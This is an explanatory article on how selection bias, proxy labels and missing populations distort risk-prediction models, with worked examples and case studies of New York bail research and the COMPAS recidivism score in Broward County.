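# Misaligned training data: selection bias, missing populations and toxic web text in systems that predict risk

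## How training data can misrepresent the people a model judges

A risk prediction system estimates the chance that a particular event will happen to a person or at a place, such as a defendant missing a court date or a patient developing sepsis. It outputs a risk score, a number that ranks people or places by that chance. A judge, doctor or lender usually sees the score before deciding what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessment tools before trial. It also describes uses in hospitals, schools, housing offices and child welfare agencies.

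Most of these systems learn from old cases. Each case has inputs, such as age, current charge and past convictions, and a label, the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a family of formulas that turn inputs into a probability, and a computer searches the family for the formula with the smallest total penalty over the training cases. In the paper, the penalty for each case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome. If a defendant missed court, a formula that gave a 90% chance of this adds a penalty of about 0.1, while one that gave a 10% chance adds about 2.3. Developers then test the chosen formula on cases they held back from training. Training and testing both use only the recorded cases,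 so a formula can do well on both and still be wrong about people whom the records leave out or describe badly.

### Four defects

Training data are misaligned when their people, labels or content differ from what the system should learn about. The standard of comparison is the target population, which means the people the model will be used on, whether or not they appear in its data. A missing population is a part of the target population that has no records or no recorded outcomes in the training data.

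Sometimes records for some of the people a model judges are missing altogether. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give the example of diagnostic tools that developers built using data from mostly white patients and doctors later used on a more mixed population. The effect depends on whether inputs and outcomes have the same relationship among the new patients. If they do, the model may still be right about each kind of patient, although its average accuracy will change with the mix. If they don't, developers can't detect the difference from the old records.

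Other people have a record but no outcome. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this defect. Selective labels are outcomes that appear only for people who received a particular decision earlier, such as loan approval. They are a common source of selection bias, the error that arises when the chance of entering the data depends on things related to the outcome.

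A label may also measure the wrong thing. Developers often cannot record the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a fraud model at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used as its label whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud. Coston also describes an admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, that learned from the school's past decisions and continued to screen out women and racial minorities.

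The remaining defect is false or hateful content, which matters most for models that learn from text. A single dataset can have several defects. Court records, for example, lack outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail, and for those who were released they usually show arrests, which are only a proxy for crimes.

### When outcomes are seen for only some people

To express selective labels in notation, let X be everything the file records about a person before the decision, and let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event happened. Let D = 1 if the outcome was observed and D = 0 if not. A court wants to know P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given what is on record. The training file contains Y only where D = 1, so a model trained on it estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance among people with the same record *whom somebody chose to release*.

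If selection depended only on recorded variables, the people selected have the same average risk as everyone with the same recorded values. Suppose a judge releases nine in ten defendants with a clean record and two in ten with a long one, choosing at random within each group. Released defendants are then safer on average than all defendants, but within each group they are a representative sample, so a model trained on them predicts the risk of both groups correctly.

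Every kind of person must also have some chance of being released, a condition statisticians call overlap. If the judge jails everyone with a long record, the data has no outcomes for those people and the model must extrapolate from others. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap rarely holds, because the cases that humans find easiest to refuse never produce an outcome.

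The equality fails when the decision-maker uses information that is related to the outcome but not recorded in the file. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls these unrecorded features U. An analyst could correct the bias with both X and U, but does not have U.

In a hypothetical group of a thousand defendants who look alike on paper, half have family support that only the judge sees, and a 10% risk of failing to appear in court. The other half lack that support and have a 50% risk. The judge releases all of the first half and 100 of the second.

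| | Family support | No family support | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| True risk | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Released | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Failures among the released | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Failures if all were released | 50 | 250 | 300 |

Of the 600 released defendants, 100 (16.7%) fail to appear. The true rate for people with this record is 30%. Since all 1,000 defendants have the same X, the model gives each of them a risk of 16.7%.

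Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, give an identity that accounts for the difference:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X) × [P(Y | X, D = 0) − P(Y | X, D = 1)]

The true risk is the risk among the released, plus the share jailed times the gap in risk between the jailed and the released. Here that is 16.7% + 0.4 × (50% − 16.7%) = 30%. The file contains every term except the risk among the jailed. Without further assumptions, the data show only that the true risk is between 10%, if none of the 400 jailed defendants would have failed, and 50%, if all of them would have. An analyst who assumes that the jailed are at least as risky as the released, and at most three times as risky, could narrow the range to between 16.7% and 30%.

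The score becomes dangerous when a court acts on it. Suppose the court replaces the judge with a rule that releases everyone whose predicted risk is below 20%. All thousand defendants qualify. The court expects 167 of them to fail, but 300 do. The failure rate in the old records was low because the judge chose whom to release, so it rises when the rule releases everyone.

Selective data can also make a model overstate risk. If a doctor orders a heart test mainly for patients who look unwell, the tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with the same chart, and a model trained on their results will overstate the risk for everyone else. If the decision-maker's impressions are unrelated to the outcome, the gap is zero and no harm follows. The size of the gap in real courts is disputed. Kleinberg and colleagues argue from New York bail cases that what judges saw beyond the file was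 mostly noise.

Past decisions provide only a partial check on a model. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a microlending company whose loan officers had produced all the data. The company could check the model's refusals against repayment records if officers had approved the loans, but it had no such records for applicants the model would have approved and officers had refused. Ulichney and Coston add that the data cannot directly test whether selection depended only on recorded variables, so someone has to know how the decisions were made. The problem can also perpetuate itself through a feedback loop, because scores that guide decisions help determine whose outcomes enter the next training dataset.

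### Calibration, and what it leaves out

Developers often defend a risk score by pointing to its calibration, meaning that about 30% of people given a risk of 30% have the outcome. Calibration is useful because a judge should be able to take a score at face value. But it is a fairly weak property. A model that gave all thousand defendants in the example a risk of 30% would be perfectly calibrated, yet the judge could not use its scores to identify who had family support.

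More seriously, developers can check calibration only against the labels they have. In the example, a score of 16.7% is calibrated among released defendants. It would also pass a check on cases held back for testing, because the same judge released those defendants. It would fail only in a check on all thousand defendants, which nobody can run because the detained defendants have no labels.

Proxy labels can also make a flawed model look sound, even when every outcome is recorded. Liu and colleagues recount a well-known case from American health care in which a score predicted patients' future medical costs as a proxy for their medical needs. The score looked well calibrated across racial groups when checked against costs. But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they faced barriers to care, and the score showed large racial disparities when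 checked against more direct measures of health.

Suppose that 20% of people in each of two neighbourhoods will commit an offence, and that police arrest half of the offenders in the first neighbourhood and a quarter in the second. A score calibrated to arrests gives 10% in the first and 5% in the second. These scores are accurate for arrests, but they underestimate offending in both neighbourhoods and make people in the first look twice as dangerous as people in the second, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

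Adding inputs to a model trained on arrests can make it worse at predicting offending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. It takes fewer offences to build up a given record there, so that person has probably offended less and, if where people live has little effect on whether they offend, will probably offend less in future. Yet the same person is more likely to be arrested again. Including neighbourhood as an input therefore improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of offending. The paper's rule is to leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated in opposite directions with the proxy (here, arrest) and the true outcome (offending).

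The rule is hard to apply because one of those correlations involves an outcome that nobody records. When the three researchers tried it on 25,918 felony arrest cases from an American county, they had to simulate the offending, and the result depended on how strongly they assumed neighbourhood and crime were linked. They also show that if the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice is sound and more inputs generally help.

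### Why more of the same data does not help

Kleinberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb in machine learning that more data beats a better algorithm. That is good advice against chance error, which shrinks as cases accumulate. Selection bias does not shrink in this way. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula in 2018 that shows why, and *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) restates it. When an analyst uses a sample average to estimate the average of a whole population,

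error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

where f is the share of the population in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome (how much it varies from person to person), and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero. The judge in the example does not: released defendants are the safer ones, and ρ works out at −0.356. With f = 0.6 and σ = 0.458, the error is −0.356 × 0.816 × 0.458, or about −13.3 percentage points, which is the distance from 30% down to 16.7%.

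If the court system collected a hundred times as many cases and judges behaved the same way, the three factors and the error would stay the same, but the estimate would look more precise. With 600 released defendants, the conventional 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 13.7% to 19.6%. With 60,000, it runs from 16.4% to 17.0%, but the true rate is still 30%. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), about a poll for the 2024 US presidential election, derives the general result that if the sampled share and the correlation stay fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

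Meng also proposed an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate. It is about 12 for both the 600 released defendants and the 60,000.

Vaccination surveys from the pandemic show how large the effect can be in practice. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated first-dose uptake by 37% on average, while a designed survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14%. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the same pattern in the United States and concluded that spending money on data quality reduces error more efficiently than spending it on quantity.

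Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that Meng's framework is suited only to giving a single best estimate of a figure for a whole population, and that the larger American survey served its intended purposes well. Their objection is fair and partly applies to risk scores. A court that only needs to rank defendants could tolerate an error that was the same for everybody, but there is seldom reason to think the error is uniform, and even a uniform error would matter to a court that reads the score as a probability. They also object that the framework assumes accurate measurement. This limits its use here, because the formula covers missing people and missing outcomes but not proxy labels.

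A different kind of data would help. If the court started recording family support, the model could estimate the risk for each half separately. The estimates would be 10% and 50%, because within each half the released defendants are no different from the jailed ones. The 100 released defendants without support would be enough for a usable estimate of that half's risk.

### Web text

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict text from a web corpus, a large collection of writing gathered from websites. This stage, called pretraining, is the largest part of their training. *Slow data public health* distinguishes "designed" health data, which researchers ideally collect so as to cover a population, from "organic" data, which are a by-product of some other activity. Web text is organic in this sense, because people wrote it to sell things, argue or pass the time. Nobody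 decided beforehand whom it should represent, so there is no agreed target population against which to measure what is missing. People who write little online hardly appear. Developers then change the mix further with data filters, which are rules or classifiers that determine which documents stay in the corpus. False and hateful passages enter the corpus in the same way as other text, in amounts that depend on the corpus and its filters. In pretraining the label is the next piece of text, so when a web page states a falsehood, the model is penalized least for predicting that falsehood word for word.

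## Bail in New York City: no outcomes for defendants who were jailed

Soon after an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial, set bail that the defendant must post to go free, or order detention without bail. New York is one of a few states where judges must by law consider only flight risk, the chance that the defendant will not return to court. This makes bail a good test of a risk score, because the law specifies the outcome that judges must predict. Missed hearings are also a more reliable label than rearrest, because the court records them itself. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) put more confidence in studies of missed hearings for this reason.

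Kleinberg and colleagues obtained records of 758,027 defendants who were arrested between 2008 and 2013 and then faced a release decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The records contain no outcome for the other 26.4%, who were jailed, so nobody knows what they would have done if released.

The researchers trained a gradient-boosted tree model only on released defendants. This method adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The inputs were age, the current charge and the past record, including earlier missed court dates, but not race. The researchers then used the model to score about 111,000 cases held out of training, including those of jailed defendants.

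The usual next step is to check the scores against the outcomes of released defendants in the test cases. The model ranked a defendant who missed court as riskier than one who did not about 71% of the time. That figure is little help in deciding whether a court should use the score, because the benefit depends on how well judges already predict risk. Even an excellent score could not improve on the decisions of judges who sorted defendants perfectly into safe and risky, while a weak score would help if judges released people at random. The score can't be compared directly with the judges' own predictions because those were not recorded.

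An early sign of a problem with the judges' choices was how they treated the 1% of defendants with the highest scores. The average predicted risk in this group was 62.6%, yet judges released 48.5% of them. Those released missed court at a rate of 56.3%. This is a little below the prediction, so judges may have picked out some of the safer people in the group, but it is still nearly four times the average for released defendants.

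Some judges may have recognized the risk and released these defendants anyway because they considered jail before trial a grave harm. The researchers compared judges with each other to distinguish those who accepted the risk from those who misjudged it.

### Judge leniency as a research tool

Supervising judges in New York's five county courthouses fill the day and night shifts from a rotating calendar, so a defendant gets whichever judge is on duty. Shifts are not assigned by lottery, and judges can ask for particular ones. But among cases from the same courthouse, month and day of the week, the choice of judge is close to random, which is called quasi-random assignment. As a partial check, Kleinberg and colleagues compared cases within these groups and found no systematic link between a judge's leniency and the defendants' recorded traits.

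The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants, and the strictest fifth released about 61%. Many defendants jailed by strict judges are therefore similar to defendants released by lenient ones, and the court knows whether the released defendants came back. Researchers can use those outcomes to estimate what some of the jailed defendants would have done if released.

*The Selective Labels Problem* turned this into a method called contraction. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 150 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 125 miss court.

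1. Take the 900 people the lenient judge released and rank them by risk score.
2. Jail the 100 with the highest scores, on paper. This leaves 800 people at liberty, the same number as the strict judge released.
3. Count the missed court dates among those 800. If 45 of the 100 people removed had missed court, 105 remain.
4. Compare 105 with the strict judge's 125.

In this example, the strict judge prevented 25 missed court dates by jailing 100 more defendants. Using the score to choose the same number of additional defendants would have prevented 45. If 130 missed court dates had remained with the score, the strict judge would have been the better predictor.

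The calculation doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. All 900 people the lenient judge released have recorded outcomes, and anyone moved from that group into jail cannot miss court by absconding. *The Selective Labels Problem* presents this as a way to compare a model with human decision-makers without estimating unobserved outcomes, even when the humans have information that the model lacks.

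### What contraction found in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues applied contraction to groups of judges, starting from the caseload of the most lenient fifth. The next most lenient fifth jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants. If these judges had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, all the additional people would have come from the riskiest 12.0% of defendants. Only a third did, and the rest came from across the range of scores, including people with low predicted risk.

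This is hard to reconcile with the idea that lenient judges simply tolerate more risk. A stricter judge whose view of who was dangerous matched the score would start by jailing the high-risk defendants whom lenient judges release.

On average, the four stricter groups of judges had a jailing rate 13.0 percentage points higher than the most lenient group, and 18.7% fewer missed court dates, which the paper calls "crime" for short. Jailing the same number of additional people in order of predicted risk would have cut missed court dates by 32.9%. Alternatively, jailing in that order would have achieved the 18.7% reduction while raising the jailing rate by only 6.3 points.

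Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the simulated policy's results, which combine lenient judges' decisions with the score, could be due to those judges being unusually good at identifying the few people who must stay in jail. If so, the people they released should be safer than people with the same recorded traits whom stricter judges released. A model trained only on defendants whom the most lenient judges released should then underestimate the risk of those whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained such a model, and its predictions for the stricter judges' defendants were about right across the whole range of risk.

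A second check used judges who were more lenient on some shifts than on others. If a judge released more people because they seemed safe in person, those people should miss fewer court dates than predicted from their files. The estimated effect was close to zero. Neither check rules out every kind of hidden skill, but together they make it an unlikely explanation for a gap this large.

A more serious limit of contraction is that it can only assess rules that jail more people than the most lenient judges do. If a rule would release someone whom even those judges would have jailed, there are no outcomes for similar defendants to compare with. Contraction therefore suits a modest policy, such as a warning that appears when a judge is about to release a high-risk defendant. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that if judges obeyed every warning, jailing an additional 1% of defendants would cut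 missed court dates by nearly 5%.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* describes contraction as a heuristic and instead treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether an outcome is recorded but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. An analyst can then work out formally which quantities the data determine and which they only limit to a range.

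### Releasing people whom judges had jailed

The best-known results from the New York study come from simulating a bolder policy, in which the court ranks every defendant by risk score and releases those with the lowest scores first. This policy would jail some people whom judges released and release some whom they jailed. With the same release rate as the judges, it led to 24.7% fewer missed court dates in the simulation. With the same rate of missed court dates, it jailed 41.8% fewer people, reducing the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to about 15.4%.

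These figures require outcomes for defendants who were jailed and so could not miss court. When the rule would have released someone whom a judge had jailed, the researchers imputed the missing outcome from the average for released defendants with similar recorded traits. They based these estimates on a separate 40% of the cases, which were not used to train the score, to avoid overstating its performance.

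Imputation understates jailed defendants' risk if judges jailed them because of something missing from the file, such as a gang tattoo, a hypothetical example from Kleinberg and colleagues. The simulated policy would then look safer than it is.

The researchers respond that the policy amounts to a series of swaps, each jailing a high-risk defendant who had been released and releasing a low-risk defendant who had been jailed. Measuring the benefit of jailing the high-risk defendants requires no imputation, because the court knows what they did after release. Most of the policy's gain came from jailing them.

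"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" also reports results under harsher assumptions. At each level of predicted risk, the calculation kept the predicted risk for the share of defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released, and raised it for everyone else. The most extreme version assumed that everyone those judges would have jailed was certain to miss court. The policy still kept 58.3% of its reduction in missed court dates, leaving about 14% fewer, or 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, leaving about 18% fewer people in jail.

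| Result from New York | Size | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court dates among the riskiest 1%, if released | 56.3% | Recorded outcomes |
| Cut in missed court dates from additional jailing | 32.9% by score, 18.7% by judges | Quasi-random assignment |
| Re-ranking everyone, same release rate | 24.7% fewer missed court dates | Imputed outcomes |
| Re-ranking everyone, same rate of missed court dates | 41.8% fewer people jailed | Imputed outcomes |
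| Re-ranking, most extreme assumption | About 14% fewer missed dates, or 18% fewer jailed | Quasi-random assignment and a worst case |

The worst case, in which every such defendant would abscond, is far too pessimistic to be a forecast, but it is useful because it shows that the benefit remains even then. It reduces the 41.8% figure more than the 24.7% figure because jailing fewer people requires releasing more defendants whose outcomes are unknown. The headline numbers are best read as estimates of what happens if judges have no useful information outside the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly gives ranges for a score's performance where judges act on private information, and exact answers only if selection depends on recorded traits alone and overlap holds.

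The same caution applies to the national version of the study. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the simulation on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties and found 18.8% less misconduct at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same rate of misconduct. The dataset did not identify the judges, so they could not use contraction.

### Do judges see something useful?

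The worst-case calculation bounds how much hidden information could weaken the result. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried to measure whether that information was useful. They trained a second model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, using the recorded traits and no data on missed hearings. This "predicted judge" captures how judges usually respond to a given file and averages out the effect of what they saw in the courtroom, such as a defendant's manner or clothes.

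The judges did worse than the model that predicts their decisions, though they should have done better if the courtroom gave them useful signals. In a contraction test, the second most lenient group of judges cut missed court dates by 9.9% when they jailed an additional 6.6% of defendants. Jailing the same number, starting with the defendants the model predicted judges were most likely to jail, would have cut missed court dates by 13.4%. Averaging over many judges might by itself make the model more accurate than a single judge, so the researchers also built separate models for individual judges with at least 5,000 cases. Those models also did better than the actual judges.

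The paper concludes that the information judges use beyond the case file is noise, but its test shows only that the noise outweighs the signal on average. Some judges may still read defendants well while others read them badly, as later research suggests.

In the simulation, releasing people by flight risk alone also reduced rearrests by 11.1% and rearrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. This matters because judges may care about more than missed hearings, and a score that beat them on flight risk could have done worse on violence. Black and Hispanic people made up 88.9% of those jailed under the judges and 90.1% under the score. When the researchers added a rule that no more Black or Hispanic defendants could be jailed than under the judges, almost all of the reduction in missed court dates remained.

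The researchers could not test whether judges gave weight to a defendant's job or family, because the records did not include them. Their best evidence was indirect. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, eight of 16 judges received guidelines based on statistical predictions and changed their decisions to fit the guidelines more closely. Judges who had already been balancing everything they cared about would have had little reason to change. But the change might also show that judges tend to follow official guidelines, so it is not strong evidence.

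### Correcting the score itself

Kleinberg and colleagues tested a score that still had the defect, because it was trained only on released defendants. They argue that this made their estimate of the gains conservative, since a better-trained score would do better. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2025), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tried to repair such a score. They used New York bail cases from the same five years, with 567,687 white and Black defendants and 265 judges.

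They were concerned with race as well as accuracy. Comparing the average scores of Black and white defendants does not settle whether a score discriminates, because the two groups may differ in how often they would really commit misconduct. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare people who would behave in the same way. Let Y\* be a defendant's misconduct potential, equal to 1 if the person would commit misconduct when released and 0 if not. Every defendant has a value of Y\*, including those who stayed in jail. Let G be 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white ones, and let Ŷ be the risk score. Discrimination is the number Δ in the regression

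Ŷ = α + ΔG + φY\* + error

If Δ is 0.02, Black defendants get scores 2 percentage points higher on average than white defendants with the same misconduct potential.

Such a gap can arise even when race is not an input. If police and prosecutors have pursued Black residents more harshly in the past, Black defendants will have more convictions than white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. A score that counts convictions will then rate the Black defendants as higher risk.

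For a linear score, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the gap splits exactly into contributions from each input:

Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

Here βₖ is the weight the score gives to input *k*, and Γₖ is the racial difference in that input among people with the same Y\*. For an invented score with two yes-or-no inputs, the calculation might look like this.

| Input | Racial difference, Γ | Weight, β | Contribution, Γβ |
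|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felony conviction | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Drunk-driving charge | −0.04 | 0.05 | −0.002 |
| Gap in scores, Δ | | | 0.013 |

Among people with the same misconduct potential, Black defendants are 10 percentage points more likely to have a felony conviction. A conviction adds 15 points to the score, so this difference raises their average score by 1.5 points. They are also 4 percentage points less likely to face a drunk-driving charge, which lowers their average score by 0.2 points. The score therefore discriminates against them by 1.3 points.

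If every Γₖ were zero, the gap would be zero whatever the weights were. Arnold and colleagues therefore "purge" each input by replacing Xₖ with Xₖ − ΓₖG. In the example, white defendants' inputs stay the same. For Black defendants, the felony input falls from 1 to 0.9 for those with a conviction and from 0 to −0.1 for those without one, while the drunk-driving input rises by 0.04. With the old weights, these changes lower each Black defendant's score by 1.3 points, which closes the gap. The researchers then fit new weights to the purged inputs, and the gap stays closed.

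An older kind of adjustment subtracts the whole racial difference in each input, including any part that reflects real differences in misconduct. It generally fails to equalize scores among people with the same Y\*. Purging removes only the difference that remains after accounting for Y\*.

### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

To purge the inputs, the researchers had to know how each one relates to Y\* among all defendants, but Y\* is missing for those who were jailed. Because the method uses only linear regressions, it needs just a few averages for the whole population rather than every person's outcome. These averages include the overall misconduct rate and its relationship with race and with each input.

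Cases are assigned to judges almost at random, so a judge who released everyone would have outcomes for a fair sample of all defendants. No such judge exists in New York, but some release 85% or more of their defendants. Arnold and colleagues plotted the misconduct rate among each judge's released defendants against the judge's release rate, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the average for all defendants.

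Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24% of released defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70% of defendants, 27% when they release 80%, and 30% when they release 90%. The rate rises because more lenient judges release more of the riskier defendants. Extending the trend to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 33% for all defendants. A model trained on released defendants would learn from a group with a misconduct rate nearer 27%.

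Extending the line means guessing how many of the defendants jailed by even the most lenient judges would commit misconduct if released. With a 90% release rate and 30% misconduct among those released, 27% of all defendants are released and commit misconduct. For the total to reach 33%, six in ten of the jailed defendants would have to commit misconduct if released. The true figure could be anywhere from 27%, if none of them would, to 37%, if all of them would. The data can't be used to determine where in that range it falls, so the 33% estimate depends on assuming that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge.

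This approach has an advantage over some other uses of judge leniency because it does not require judges to agree on who is dangerous, or a strict judge to jail everyone whom a lenient judge would jail. It does assume that judges affect misconduct only by deciding whether to release a defendant, which does not fully hold in a system with money bail. Two judges might set different bail amounts that a defendant could pay, and the higher amount would give the defendant a stronger reason to return to court.

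### What the correction achieved

Arnold and colleagues first built a conventional score from 12 inputs of the kind courts commonly use, trained on released defendants. Black defendants scored 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all the inputs contributed to the gap. Purging removed the gap and also made the score more accurate, lowering its mean squared error (the average squared difference between score and outcome) by 12.1%.

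The authors call this a rare "free lunch" because the score became both fairer and more accurate, but the two benefits came from different steps. When they corrected only for the jailed defendants' missing outcomes, squared error fell by about 12.5% and the racial gap hardly moved. When they then purged the inputs, the gap vanished and squared error rose slightly.

There is a reason to be careful with the 12.1%. Nobody can calculate squared error directly for people without outcomes. The researchers obtained it by expanding the square. For a score X′b, where X holds the inputs and b the weights,

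E[(Y\* − X′b)²] = E[Y\*²] − 2b′E[XY\*] + b′E[XX′]b

The last term comes directly from the records, but the first two contain the extrapolated averages. The selection-corrected weights are chosen to minimize this same estimated error, so they were certain to do better than the conventional weights on this measure, and only the size of the improvement was in doubt. If the extrapolation is wrong, both the score and the estimate of its error are wrong. A trial that released a random sample of defendants would provide an independent check, but courts would have obvious difficulties with it.

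The estimate of discrimination in the conventional score is more stable, staying between 2.4 and 2.7 points whether the researchers extrapolated with a straight line, a quadratic curve or a more flexible local fit. For the score that corrected only the missing outcomes, the gap ranged from 2.1 points with a straight line to 4.2 with a quadratic curve. The purging step also worked reasonably well without comparisons between judges, leaving a gap of 0.4 points or less when the researchers calculated the racial differences from released defendants alone. A court with only one judge could therefore try this step, although it would lose the correction that improved accuracy.

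"Misconduct potential" here covers both missed hearings and rearrest, and an arrest is only a proxy for a crime. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, part of that difference enters Y\*, and purging cannot remove it. The gap in the conventional score was 1.1 points when missed hearings were the only outcome. That version is less affected by differences in policing, but it predicts a narrower outcome.

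Purging guarantees a zero gap for linear scores, which include the most widely used bail tools, but not for the boosted trees in the Kleinberg study. For those, Arnold and colleagues suggest subtracting the average gap from Black defendants' finished scores. They also accept that a score that is fair by their definition will generally be unfair by some other definition.

A court that uses the conventional score, which does not include race, may still face a claim of disparate impact. This doctrine in American discrimination law applies to neutral-looking rules that burden one group more than another without adequate justification. To purge the inputs, the court must put each defendant's race into the calculation, which invites a claim of disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of race. The legal standing of the corrected scores is unclear, according to the paper. A court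 could find the correction unlawful even though it removes a racial gap.

### Judges' mistakes and judges' overrides

Both New York studies simulate what would happen if a score made the bail decisions. In practice a judge sees the score and may ignore it, so the score's value depends on how well judges choose when to disagree with it.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a later study of the New York records by Rambachan (2024) made weaker assumptions than Kleinberg and colleagues about what judges are trying to achieve. It estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with a model's, in the kinds of case where they err, gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Replacing every decision gave mixed results that depended on how heavily one weighs jail against misconduct. This supports using scores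 more narrowly than to re-rank all defendants.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received a score with a recommendation and often overrode it. A judge may override the score just to release more people. To separate that preference from skill at predicting misconduct, the researchers compared the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the rate expected from following the score while releasing the same share of defendants. Following the score would have meant releasing some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers estimated those people's outcomes by extrapolating across judges, much as in the New York correction.

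On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better with their overrides than if they had chosen at random. The results were similar when the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used upper and lower limits for defendants beyond that point, so the findings do not depend on extrapolating further.

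The skilled judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information outside the file. Angelova and colleagues repeated the test of the predicted judge and found that skilled judges outperformed a model of their own decisions, while unskilled judges did worse than theirs. This qualifies the claim from New York that judges' private information is noise. It was noise for most judges in the city they studied, but a few used it well, which an average over all judges would not show.

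The less skilled judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money. Skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but their backgrounds were otherwise similar, so a court could not easily identify them in advance and let only them override the algorithm.

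A field trial has so far shown much less benefit than the simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized field trial of a risk score in court, which Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed. The trial covered 1,891 cases and used the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on nine factors. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't see them. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations on their own would have misclassified more defendants than the judges did and imposed cash bail too often. Kleinberg and colleagues had tested a more flexible model on a different outcome, so the two results do not contradict each other, but a court that adopts a simple points system cannot expect the gains simulated for New York.

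## COMPAS in Broward County, Florida: rearrest used as a measure of reoffending

The New York studies could use missed hearings, which courts record themselves. There is no equally complete record of new crimes, because many offenders are never caught. The best-known score that predicts new crimes is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The company Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it and keeps the formula secret. Defendants in Broward County answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software gives them scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them concern a person's needs and are not used in the risk score.

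In 2016 the American news organization ProPublica tested the score against later arrests and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The sheriff's office gave the reporters the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 who received a score before trial, because the county uses COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release. They searched the county clerk's records up to April 1, 2016, matching people by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. The reporters counted anyone arrested again within two years as a recidivist, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. The file they used to calculate error rates covers 7,214 people.

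In *Machine Bias*, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported that the score's errors differed for Black and white defendants. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received such a score. Among those rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score.

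equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the conclusion that the score is racially biased. The company's defence rests on a form of calibration. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a given score meant roughly the same thing for both groups.

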